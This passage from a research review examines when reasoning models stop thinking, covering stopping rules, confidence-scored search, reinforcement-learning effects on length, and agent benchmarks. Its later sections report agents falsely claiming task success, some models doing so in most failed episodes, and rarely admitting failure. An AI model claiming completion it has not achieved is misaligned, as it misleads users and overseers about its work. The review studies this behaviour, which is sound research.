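| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 6.1 | 19.2 |

The single-signal rules saved less than stopping at a fixed length in 13 of the 15 combinations, partly because the procedure tested four of them together, which made each harder to certify. The signals can also trigger a stop while the answer is still wrong. When Qwen3-32B had to work out a person's age, which was 109, its forced answers at increasing lengths were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that stops when two answers in a row agree would have stopped at token 128 with the answer 99. Avoiding such losses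 requires a strict threshold, and then the rule seldom stops a chain early.

Averaged over all 15 combinations, the learned rule saved 22.7 per cent of tokens and the fixed length saved 20.5 per cent. The learned rule was clearly better for the Qwen3 models on free-form mathematics, but the fixed length was better for every model on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The full chain was wrong on 18 to 41 per cent of those questions, and cutting a chain short does not lower accuracy if it would have failed anyway.

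For the same reason, Dong and colleagues trained their rule to predict whether stopping would miss a correct answer that further reasoning would reach, instead of whether the current answer was right. With Qwen3 on mathematics problems, a rule trained to predict whether the current answer was right saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less. This supports the earlier argument that a stopping rule needs to compare the current answer with the result of further reasoning.

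Dong and colleagues also tried a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. Its AUC was 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, and it saved 14.1 and 18.9 per cent of tokens, less than the learned rule on both. Both AUCs are well below the 0.84 that Zhang and colleagues reported on MATH, but Zhang's probe read the hidden state just after the model had stated an answer, while Dong's read it at fixed lengths, often in mid-argument. Asking for an answer seems to produce information that is hard to find in the hidden state beforehand. The probe has an advantage when each forced answer takes a lot of compute, because it needs only one. Dong and colleagues tested a single simple probe on one model, and a better one might close the gap.

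None of these rules carried over safely to new kinds of question. The learned rule for Qwen3-8B lost 21.6 per cent of questions, more than four times the permitted share, when it was moved from GSM8K to MATH-500 without recalibration.

The larger Qwen3 model wrote shorter chains than the smaller one on GSM8K and MATH-500, but it did not stop closer to the necessary length, since the learned rule could still remove a slightly larger share of its chains.

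### Searching for confident endings

All these rules stop the model from outside. The search that Huang and colleagues offer as evidence of a built-in sense of when to stop uses only the probabilities a model assigns to its own text, not its activations. It scores a partial chain of $k$ tokens by the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\Phi(y_{\le k}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

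A made-up example shows how scoring whole stretches of text differs from sampling one token at a time. Suppose that at a paragraph break "Wait" has a probability of 60 per cent and "So" has 40. After "Wait", the text is harder to predict, and each of the next 19 tokens has a probability of 60 per cent. After "So", the model moves straight to a conclusion, and each has 95 per cent. Sampling takes the "Wait" route more often. But the geometric mean of the 20 token probabilities is 60 per cent on that route and 91 per cent on the other, so a search that scores whole stretches picks the route that concludes sooner.

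The search keeps $m$ partial chains. At each step, it extends every chain with its $2m$ most probable next tokens, giving $2m^2$ candidates, and keeps the $m$ with the highest average. When the end-of-thinking token appears among the candidates and ranks high enough, the search accepts that chain, and the model writes its answer.

Huang and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 MATH-500 problems. Ordinary sampling reached 84 per cent accuracy with 3,419 tokens per response. The search that used average probability across the whole chain reached 92 per cent with 2,609 tokens. A version that kept the chains with the most probable latest token used only 2,129 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 79 per cent. Scoring the whole chain therefore picked stopping points that were better as well as earlier than those of ordinary sampling.

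The gain over ordinary sampling is harder to interpret because the baseline used a temperature of 1.0, which samples improbable tokens more often than the 0.6 that Dong and colleagues say the developers recommend. Some of the eight extra correct answers may have come from avoiding those tokens.

At any point in a chain, the average and the next-token probability rank the possible next tokens in the same order, because the text so far adds the same amount to each. Averaging therefore doesn't move the end-of-thinking token up the ranking, and ordinary sampling misses these endings mostly because it seldom follows the chains that lead to them.

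SAGE, the practical version, works with whole reasoning steps. It samples $2m$ possible next steps for each chain, keeps the best by average probability, and accepts a chain when a step ends with the end-of-thinking token. Sampling more steps makes it more likely that one will end the chain. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of eight does is 7.7 per cent. Shorter responses alone would therefore prove little, but SAGE's responses were also more accurate than those of a version that sampled one step at a time.

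Huang and colleagues measure late stopping by dividing the number of steps a model takes to first reach the right answer by the total number of steps. A value of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. In one response, the answer appeared after 500 tokens and the model wrote 452 more. In all three models they examined, more than half of the correct responses scored below 1. The measure covers only responses that ended correctly, so it shows wasted steps but not cases where extra steps turned a right answer into a wrong one.

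SAGE-RL adds the SAGE search to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. For each training problem, six responses come from ordinary sampling and two from SAGE. After training, the model runs without the search. In the table, "plain" training uses the same reinforcement learning method, GRPO, but all eight responses come from ordinary sampling.

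| Model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, original | 83.2% | 4,882 | 20.9% | 11,669 |
| plain | 83.6% | 3,907 | 24.1% | 8,263 |
| with SAGE | 84.8% | 2,915 | 26.5% | 7,479 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 91.6% | 3,871 | 37.1% | 12,540 |
| plain | 92.0% | 3,219 | 38.4% | 10,123 |
| with SAGE | 93.0% | 2,141 | 38.0% | 6,583 |
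| Qwen3-8B, original | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| plain | 93.6% | 4,470 | 66.6% | 13,981 |
| with SAGE | 95.0% | 3,015 | 66.6% | 10,052 |

Plain training already shortened the responses, so it is the fair baseline for SAGE. Compared with plain training, SAGE used 25 to 33 per cent fewer tokens on MATH-500 and was 1.0 to 1.4 points more accurate. On AIME 2025, only the smallest model was more accurate with SAGE than with plain training. Qwen3-8B's AIME accuracy fell by about a point as its responses got shorter, although The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports no loss of accuracy.

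The trained models also wrote fewer steps after the first correct one. Two short examples out of eight were enough to change when they stopped, which is good evidence that their stopping was easy to improve. It doesn't show whether the models could already recognize when to stop or learned to in training.

### Changing activations to change length

Unlike probes and searches, steering changes the model's activations while it is writing. Researchers find a direction in the hidden states associated with some behaviour, then add a multiple of it to those states at each step.

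*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered a model's activations towards or away from the hidden states typical of the end of a reasoning chain. Steering towards them shortened the reasoning, and steering away lengthened it. Weak steering changed accuracy by about 1 per cent. When the steering was strong, the model began to repeat itself in loops, so the added length was no longer useful reasoning. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) found that steering one group of layers changed the length of thinking roughly in proportion to the steering strength, while steering comparable groups had less effect. Steering towards longer thinking also raised the probability of words that begin a re-examination.

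In an example from *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025), a model took 17 steps to solve a problem. Suppressing the activity linked to changes of approach cut the number of steps to 12, and strengthening that activity raised it to 45. The model reached the same correct answer all three times.

These experiments show that activations affect when a chain ends, but not that the model stops because it judges its answer to be right. Changing the activations to make "Wait" less likely shortens every chain, whether the current answer is right or wrong.

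A model can also track an ending that doesn't depend on correctness. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studied a model writing sentences of a set length and traced the ending to three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One was most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one near the end, so together they tracked the distance to the target length. The steering studies describe no comparable mechanism for stopping because the answer is right.

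### Present in the model or used by it

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use that information. The early exits show that models often continue after a probe gives a high probability that the answer is right, but this could happen even if the models do use the information.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains why a probe and a model's output test different things. Let $Z$ be the fact of interest, $R$ the final hidden state, $S$ the scores the model gives to its options, and $\hat{Z}$ the option with the highest score. If $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Z$, then

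$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z}).$$

Each stage is computed from the one before, so it can lose information about $Z$ but cannot add any. A fact may be perfectly readable from the hidden state, and even from the scores, while the top choice is the same in every case.

Suppose the end-of-thinking token has a probability of 1 per cent after a wrong answer and 3 per cent after a right one, while "Wait" has 60 per cent after both. A probe could still tell the two cases apart every time. A model that always writes its most probable token would keep thinking in both cases. With ordinary sampling, the model would stop after an average of about 33 such points if the answer was right and 100 if it was wrong. It would be using the information only weakly, and an outside rule could still save many tokens.

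Evidence from other tasks suggests that models can hold information without acting on it. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right value in 73.9 per cent of cases where the model had given a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance. But a probe can also recover information that plays no part in how the model does the task. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites research in which probes recovered properties that the task didn't require, including artificial noise.

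Steering along a probe's own direction tests more directly whether a model uses the information the probe detects, and the results so far are mostly negative. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to detect chains that carry an error forward, then pushed the activations along its direction. The error rate changed no more than it did with a random direction. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to raise the looped model's success, and none worked consistently. The models may still use the information, since a probe's direction may only be correlated with the one the model uses. Conversely, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that steering changed the output for 5 of 72 combinations of task and model even though three decoding methods had failed to find the answer in the hidden states.

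None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle whether a model uses its internal signal of correctness to decide when to stop. That experiment would hold the text fixed just after the model states a right answer, then change only the part of the activations that signals correctness. If this made the end-of-thinking token less likely, and a random change of the same size did not, the model would be using the signal to stop.

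Continuing despite a confident signal can also be sensible. An answer with a 0.9 probability of being right is still wrong one time in ten. If training rewards only right answers and doesn't penalize length, another check is worth making even when it will usually confirm the answer. A model could then have good information about its answer, use it, and still write far more than a user who pays for every token would want.

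## How training changes when a model stops

A model with good information about its answer will stop in time only if training has reinforced stopping. Most reasoning models are trained with outcome reinforcement learning, which rewards a response when its final answer is correct. The reward doesn't indicate when the model should have stopped, and a response that hits the token limit before answering usually gets no more reward than a wrong one.

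### One reward for the whole chain

GRPO, the method behind the "plain" training that Huang and colleagues compared with SAGE, has the model write a group of responses to each problem. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If four of eight responses are right and a right answer earns 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Right responses get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1.

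Training then raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. If a correct response reaches its answer after 1,000 tokens and checks it for another 2,000, all 3,000 tokens get an advantage of +1. If another response finds the answer but is still checking it at the token limit, all its tokens get −1, including those that led to the answer.

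Whether this favours checking depends on how many tokens remain before the limit. Suppose the current answer is right 80 per cent of the time and one more check would raise that to 84 per cent. With plenty of tokens left, checking earns more reward, however long it takes. If the check has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the limit, accuracy drops to $0.9 \times 84 = 75.6$ per cent, and stopping earns more.

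GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length. Each token in a wrong 10,000-token response therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token response, so training discourages long failures only weakly. DR-GRPO, a variant that *Know When to Stop* uses as a baseline, removes this division, and earlier work found that it shortens wrong responses.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using rewards only for correctness and format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose during training, and so did the number of words associated with checking, both before and after the first correct answer in the chain.

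On the same problem, correct responses also repeated their final answer more often than wrong ones did. Wei and colleagues argue that GRPO therefore rewards the repetition along with the solution. The correlation is enough for GRPO to do so, but it doesn't show that repetition helps. Wrong responses may repeat their final answer less simply because they changed answers along the way and reached the last one late.

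### Finishing before the limit

When the limit is tight, the same kind of training can make chains shorter. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measures this by treating accuracy under a token limit as a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share finished} \times \text{accuracy once finished}.$$

If a model finishes 60 per cent of problems and gets half of those right, its accuracy is 30 per cent. If it learns to finish 80 per cent and still gets half of those right, its accuracy rises to 40 per cent with no better reasoning. If it also gets 55 per cent of finished problems right instead of 50, its accuracy rises to 44 per cent. Under Yang's method, 11 points of that 14-point gain would be attributed to finishing more problems and 3 to greater accuracy on finished ones.

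In a small training run, almost all of the gain came from the model finishing more of its responses. Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on physics problems with a limit of about 12,000 tokens and tested it on 87 hard problems not seen in training. Its score rose from 16 to 26 per cent. The share of responses it finished rose from 39 to 69 per cent, while accuracy on finished responses stayed at 38 per cent. On the 49 problems with a finished response both before and after training, accuracy didn't change (interval −3.2 to +3.4 points). Words such as "wait" and "actually" appeared half as often per response after training.

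Finishing before the limit is easy to learn because it helps on every problem, whereas a particular physics trick helps on only a few. The effect of finishing therefore adds up across the training data. Early in the run, whether a response finished explained 48 per cent of the differences in reward within a group.

The model learned less about finishing in a second run with a longer limit of about 16,000 tokens, but its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on problems it had finished both before and after training. When Yang cut this model's responses at 12,000 tokens, it scored 20.2 per cent, against 24.2 for the model trained with the shorter limit. Only one run used the longer limit, and it stopped after 40 updates.

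The pattern is different in Yang's larger comparison, which covers 20 publicly released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with outcome reinforcement learning. Yang compared each with the reasoning model it started from, using eight responses to each of 300 physics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which the original models often reached before finishing, changes in whether responses finished accounted for 82 per cent of the change in performance on physics and MATH-500 together, counting both gains and losses.

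Given more tokens, the original models could already solve many of the problems that training helped with at these tight limits. Yang selected problems on which training had improved both finishing and accuracy at 4,000 tokens, then scored both sets of models on separate responses to those problems. The trained models got 68 per cent right and the originals 44 per cent. With 64,000 tokens, the originals reached 80 per cent.

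The results changed when Yang tested each model at the limit used in its own training. For 16 of the 20, the original model already finished at least 93 per cent of its responses within that limit. The accuracy of finished responses rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average, while changes in how often responses finished contributed only 0.2 points. The table shows six of the 20 models on physics problems.

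| Trained model | Limit | Share finished, before and after | Points from finishing | Points from accuracy once finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 8k | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek, 1.5B | 16k | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 32k | 99% → 100% | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 24k | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 |
| QuestA, 1.5B | 24k | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 |
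| Polaris, 1.7B | 48k | 99% → 90% | −2.7 | +2.3 |

QuestA's finishing rate fell by 17 points, but its points from finishing are small because Yang leaves out problems that the original model finished eight times without a right answer. The accuracy column can also mislead, because when a model finishes more problems, the additional ones are usually harder. On problems that both versions of ProRL v2 finished, accuracy rose by 2.3 points instead of falling. Grading also accounts for some of the gains in accuracy. Yang compared right and wrong answers from a sample of 40 problems where training had improved accuracy, and 12 of the pairs differed only in form or in how the grader had treated them.

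ProRL v2 learned to fit its answers inside a short limit, though its training included a length penalty for part of the time. Polaris, which had a far longer limit and no length penalty, learned to write more. On recent competition maths, the share of its responses that finished within 48,000 tokens fell from 98 per cent before training to 64 per cent after. Outcome reinforcement learning also lengthened the responses of Qwen2.5-7B, which began with short answers. The share that finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98 to 65 per cent. These cases fit Yang's explanation that training moves a model towards the length that earns the most reward under its limit. They also explain why Wei and colleagues saw checking increase while Yang saw signs of hesitation fall in a small run.

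### Training a model to stop sooner

The simplest remedy is a bonus for short correct responses, which *Know When to Stop* tests on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The shortest correct response in a group gets a bonus of 0.2, and a correct response twice as long gets half as much. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 60.5 per cent before training, 61.8 per cent with plain GRPO and 58.5 per cent with the bonus. Averaged over four maths tests, accuracy was almost the same with the bonus as with plain GRPO.

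A bonus for short responses can only reward those that the model writes. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, sampled 500 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to one maths problem and found hardly any under 1,000 tokens. Their method, JET, creates short responses from long ones. The model writes complete chains of reasoning, then the software cuts each chain at several points and makes the model answer from there. Both the full and the cut responses enter the training group.

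JET gives a length reward only to correct responses, and shorter ones get more. If three correct responses have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and the smallest length reward is 0.2, they might get 1, 0.6 and 0.2. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for JET than for the ideal stopping rules, which looked for a correct answer at any cut. If the model guesses correctly half the time at some cut, JET's training also counts the half it gets wrong.

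Han and colleagues based JET on the idea that models gather most of the information they need early in the chain. They tested this on MATH-500 by cutting short chains that had reached correct answers. Keeping the first three-quarters of the chain preserved over 90 per cent of those answers, but keeping the first half preserved only about 75 per cent.

Wei and colleagues make a more exact comparison with a method called Dynamic Rollout Editing. A program finds the first sentence in a chain that contains the right answer. That sentence may be in the middle of a calculation, so the program tries each sentence ending from there in turn, adding the words "Final Answer" and letting the model continue. It cuts the chain at the first ending where the model gives the right answer and closes its thinking. The model then writes a new solution for the user, which must also be right.

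An edited response gets a score of 1, the correct but longer original gets 0, and a wrong response gets −1. If a group contains two correct originals and two accepted edits, the mean score is 0.5, and the edits have an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. Applying that −1 to the whole original would make the reasoning that found the answer less likely. Training therefore ignores the part the original shares with its edit and lowers the probability of only the text after it.

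*Know When to Stop* describes DASH, a method that gives different credit to different parts of one reasoning chain. It divides the chain wherever the model states an answer. Suppose the right answer is 15 and a chain states 12, 15, 15 and finally 12. The text before the first 12 gets weak positive credit, because the chain later reaches the right answer. The text between the first 12 and the first 15 gets full positive credit, and the text leading to the second 15 gets less. The text leading back to 12 gets negative credit, which in one version becomes more negative towards the end of that stretch.

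| Method and model | Tokens saved | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| JET, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.3% on Olympiad problems | Up 4.6% on the same problems |
| Dynamic Rollout Editing, three Qwen3 models | 22 to 28% on average, against the original models | −2.5 to +1.7 points on AIME 2024 to 2026 |
| DASH, Nemotron 4B | None, against DR-GRPO alone | +3.1 points on AIME 2024, −2.8 on AIME 2025 |

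The rows use different models, tests and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some of JET's improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general, since Huang and colleagues found that plain training shortened the same small model's responses and raised its accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also trained each model with plain GRPO on the same problems, which gives a comparison for the editing results. Plain GRPO saved only 2 to 9 per cent of the thinking tokens, and adding a length penalty saved 2 to 6 per cent. With editing, the two smaller models kept their average accuracy. The 30-billion-parameter model fell from 80.8 to 79.8 per cent with editing and to 78.7 with plain GRPO. On AIME 2026, where it lost the most accuracy, it fell from 89.0 to 86.5 per cent with editing and to 84.6 with plain GRPO. The shorter chains are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the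 loss.

DASH made responses 0.03 per cent longer than DR-GRPO alone, so it changed what the model wrote more than when it stopped. The model announced a change of approach 41 per cent less often, and average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 58.1 to 59.5 per cent. Length may have barely changed partly because DASH still gives positive credit to text that merely confirms a right answer. The DASH paper concludes that the method has the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but it reports 47.5 per cent for DASH and 50.3 for DR-GRPO. Accuracy on the easier MATH-500 was also 1.7 points lower than the original model's.

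### Responses that end mid-sentence

Training can also make models stop too early. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on conversations written by another language model. The models first learned to imitate the preferred responses and then to favour them over rejected ones. They didn't write reasoning chains, and no reward depended on a correct answer.

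With more of this data, some of the models stopped mid-sentence more often. On a test of helpfulness, the share of Olmo-3-7B's responses that were unfinished rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent at the largest budget, 1,000 dollars, which buys about 98,000 training examples. The share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred its responses to reference responses fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, the share of unfinished responses rose from 1.6 to 8.1 per cent as its results declined.

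The effect varied, and Llama-3.1-8B changed by only about one point on helpfulness at the largest budget. The measure can also count harmless endings. Models trained on human-written summaries often left out the final full stop, as those summaries do, and responses without it lost no more often than others.

Banerjee and colleagues treat the broken endings as a sign of too much training on data from a single small model, but they don't isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, a response that breaks off mid-sentence is visibly incomplete, so a model can become more likely to produce the token that ends a response without judging that the response is complete.

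### A criterion or a habit

A model may learn to stop when it can tell from its work that nothing remains to be done, or it may learn to stop after writing about as much as was rewarded in training. These behaviors can look identical on familiar problems, where the usual length is about right. A model could also learn to stop whenever it has stated an answer, right or wrong. Agents could similarly learn to declare a task finished if doing so earned a reward whether or not the work was done.

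Researchers could test whether a model stops because a criterion is met or because its chain has reached a habitual length. They could place the same finished solution early in one chain and several thousand tokens later in another, after harmless filler. A model that uses a criterion would write about the same amount after the solution in both chains. A model that stops at a habitual length would end both chains at about the same total length, so it would write much more after the early solution. Researchers could then replace the correct solution with one that contains a visible error to see whether the model stops at any stated answer.

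Another test would be to train two copies of a model under different token limits and compare them on problems that both can solve well within those limits. If the models had learned a criterion for when a task is finished, they would stop at similar points. Yang's two small runs come close to this test, and the lower score of the model trained with the longer limit suggests that it had learned to work at greater length. But the test problems were hard and many responses ran out of tokens, so the result doesn't show where either model would stop on a problem it had comfortably solved.

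New kinds of task are a further test, because a habit learned on maths should work poorly on them. Han and colleagues report that JET's early stopping generalises to other reasoning tests. Wei and colleagues trained only on maths problems, then measured how much less their edited models thought on other tasks.

| Model | Competition maths | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 31% | 30% | 17% |
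| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 29% | 23% | 10% |

The savings carried over well to science but much less to programming. The smaller savings in programming seem more likely to come from a failure to recognize when a program is finished than from there being less waste to remove. Guan and colleagues found about as much waste in programming as on AIME, though in different models.

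Wei and colleagues also found that most of the reduction in reasoning on AIME came after the first right answer, while the reasoning before it shrank much less. A general habit of writing less should have shortened both parts more evenly. The models also don't seem to stop at just any answer. If they did, they would have failed the problems on which they first state a wrong answer and then correct it, but the two smaller models kept their average accuracy.

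Training on outcome rewards alone seems mainly to teach a model to reason for a length that suits the training limit. Training on edited chains seems to make stopping depend on the answer itself, at least on problems whose answers resemble those in training. About as much could be cut from the 30-billion-parameter model's chains as from the 4-billion one's, so the larger model was more accurate without being much better at stopping.

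## Agent tests that score the work and the claim of completion separately

It is hard to tell from a reasoning chain alone whether a model stopped because it was finished or because it had written the usual amount. This is easier to study in agents, because their work leaves a state that a verifier can check. But an ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish between three failures: never reaching the goal, reaching it without stopping, and falsely claiming to have reached it.

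Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks on a benchmark that gives credit only if the agent reaches the goal and then stops.

| | Reached and reported | Reached, never reported | Not reached, admitted | Not reached, claimed as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Agent B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent C | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

All three agents score 40 per cent. Agent A needs more skill, agent B needs to stop when it has finished, and agent C's reports are unreliable. Scoring only the final state would raise agent B to 90 per cent but leave A and C tied. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which an evaluator checks the final state regardless of what the agent declared. False claims earn no credit in such a test, but researchers would also have to score the claim to tell A from C.

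### Household tasks with a mandatory report

VIGIL, a test by Chen and colleagues, has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, divided equally among eight kinds of task. In the four simpler kinds, the agent points at an object, walks up to one, finds one that is out of view, or reports whether one is open or closed, on or off. In the other four, it operates an object in view, searches for an object and operates it, moves things between containers, or clears an obstacle first. Step limits range from 5 for pointing to 40 for clearing an obstacle.

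The agent sees the current image and the text of its last 20 turns, but no earlier images. It gets no confirmation that a click opened a fridge, so it must compare the new image with whatever it wrote down before.

World-state completion, $W$, is 1 if the goal condition holds when the episode ends and 0 otherwise. Benchmark success, $B$, also requires a correct final report:

$$B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } W = 1 \text{ and the agent ended with a report that matches the final state} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

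The difference $W - B$ is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but got no credit. False completion claims don't affect it, because both scores are zero when the goal is unmet, so Chen and colleagues count those claims separately. The difference can't be calculated if later users report only one score, as *EmbodiExp* (2026) does with $W$.

$W$ can also miss some failures to stop, because its definition counts a task as incomplete if the agent walks up to its target and then wanders off. The exception is the search for a hidden object, which counts as complete after one sighting.

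Chen and colleagues compared 20 models and examined ten in more detail. The table shows seven of those ten. The column for wrong reports is the number of completed episodes minus the correct and missing reports.

| Model | Goal reached ($W$) | Reached and correctly reported ($B$) | Reached, no report | Reached, wrong report | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 9 | 225 |
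| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 16 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 24 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 189 | 166 | 37 | 153 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 307 | 264 | 21 | 22 | 260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 41 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 26 | 650 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same number of episodes, but InternVL falls 197 episodes, or 19.7 points, behind when success also requires a correct report. InternVL left 184 more completed episodes unreported than Doubao, reported 8 more incorrectly, and completed 5 fewer. False claims of completion cannot explain the difference, although *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, attributes it partly to them. InternVL made far fewer false claims than Doubao.

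### What agents do after reaching the goal

Agents that correctly report reaching the goal do so quickly, with an average delay of 0.9 to 1.9 steps across the ten models. Agents that don't report soon after reaching the goal mostly continue until they run out of steps. InternVL never reported in 201 of its 399 completed episodes, and most of its actions after reaching the goal were navigation commands. Qwen3-VL-32B behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common action after reaching the goal was to report it.

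Pointing tasks account for 79 of the 225 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal without getting credit. A correct click in these tasks changes nothing in the house, so the next image doesn't show that the task is done, and the agent has to rely on its own judgment of where it clicked. The lack of feedback doesn't fully explain InternVL's missed credit, because Doubao pointed correctly in about as many episodes and received credit for 94 out of 96.

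Thinking before each action made Qwen3-VL-32B much more likely to report success, whether or not it had reached the goal. With thinking turned on, it reached the goal less often but scored higher, because it left only 21 completed episodes unreported instead of 166. It also made 260 false claims of success instead of 153. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions reached the goal less often and scored lower with thinking than without it.

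Chen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every episode had ended with a claim of success. InternVL's score would have risen from 17.4 to 29.1 per cent, although it would have claimed success in all 601 episodes where it had not reached the goal. A high $B$ is therefore not evidence that an agent's claims are accurate, because an agent that makes a false claim loses only the chance to finish the task in its remaining steps.

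### False claims with no progress

Claude Sonnet 4 filed a report in 94 per cent of the episodes where it had reached the goal and in 92 per cent of those where it had not, so its decision to report hardly depended on whether the work was done. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 99 and 57 per cent. InternVL reported in only 14 per cent of the episodes it had failed, but it also filed no report in half of those it had completed, so its small number of false claims is better explained by infrequent reporting than by good judgment.

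Chen and colleagues measured how far each agent had got when it falsely claimed success. Their progress score runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures such as distance to the target and the state of the relevant objects. Across the ten models, 65 to 88 per cent of false success claims came from agents with a score of exactly 0. False claims from agents that had nearly finished were rare or absent.

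The design cannot show whether these agents misjudged the scene or reported "success" by default to end the task. An agent that clicks on the wrong cup in a pointing task makes zero progress, but it has tried to do what was asked, and its claim of success may be an honest mistake.

The state-checking episodes offer some evidence of misjudgment. The agent looks at an object and chooses between two labels, so guessing would be right half the time. When the object was in view at the end, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right label 62 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 78 per cent. In one episode, Doubao looked at a closed microwave and reported that it was open. A model that often makes such errors will sometimes claim success by mistake, but these errors don't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 almost always ended by claiming success.

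Researchers could also separate the explanations by stopping the agent just before a false claim and asking, without ending the episode, whether the fridge is open or closed. If the agent correctly answers "closed" and then reports that it has opened the fridge, it has not misjudged the scene.

The agents rarely admitted failure, even though they could choose the status "fail" and the instructions warned them not to claim success on weak evidence. Subtracting the correct and false claims of success from all reports leaves about 6 admissions of failure in Gemini 3.1 Pro's 423 unfinished episodes, 13 in Claude Sonnet 4's 748 and 108 in GPT-5.4's 708.

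Adding a more explicit way to give up can help, at least in software work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave eight models repair tasks with a planted obstacle. When the obstacle required outside help, 98.6 per cent of runs gathered enough evidence to show this, yet 33.5 per cent still used up their budget. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent overall. The effect was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. A few agents also handed over tasks they could have finished.

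The wording of the report affects VIGIL's results too. GPT-5.4 made 540 false reports, of which only 302 were claims of success. Given the scoring rules, most of the rest were probably state labels given on tasks that called for "success" or "fail". On such a task, an agent that opens a fridge and truthfully reports "open" scores zero. This may explain why GPT-5.4 completed 13 of the tasks that involved operating a visible object but received credit for only one.

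### Adding feedback on actions

An agent may fail to report completion because it runs out of steps while bumping into furniture. To test this, Chen and colleagues added two signals after each action, which indicated whether the agent was too far from an object to operate it and whether something was blocking its path. Neither signal revealed whether the agent had reached the goal. The table gives the changes in percentage points for six of the ten models.

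| Model | Goal reached | Reached and correctly reported | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The first three models completed more tasks and reported nearly all of the additional ones. InternVL's results hardly changed, even though its blocked moves fell from about 12 to 7 per episode. Bad navigation is therefore not the main reason it ends episodes without a report. Claude Sonnet 4 took 10.8 steps on average instead of 6.8 and made far fewer false reports. However, it made almost no additional correct reports, and more of its episodes ended with no report.

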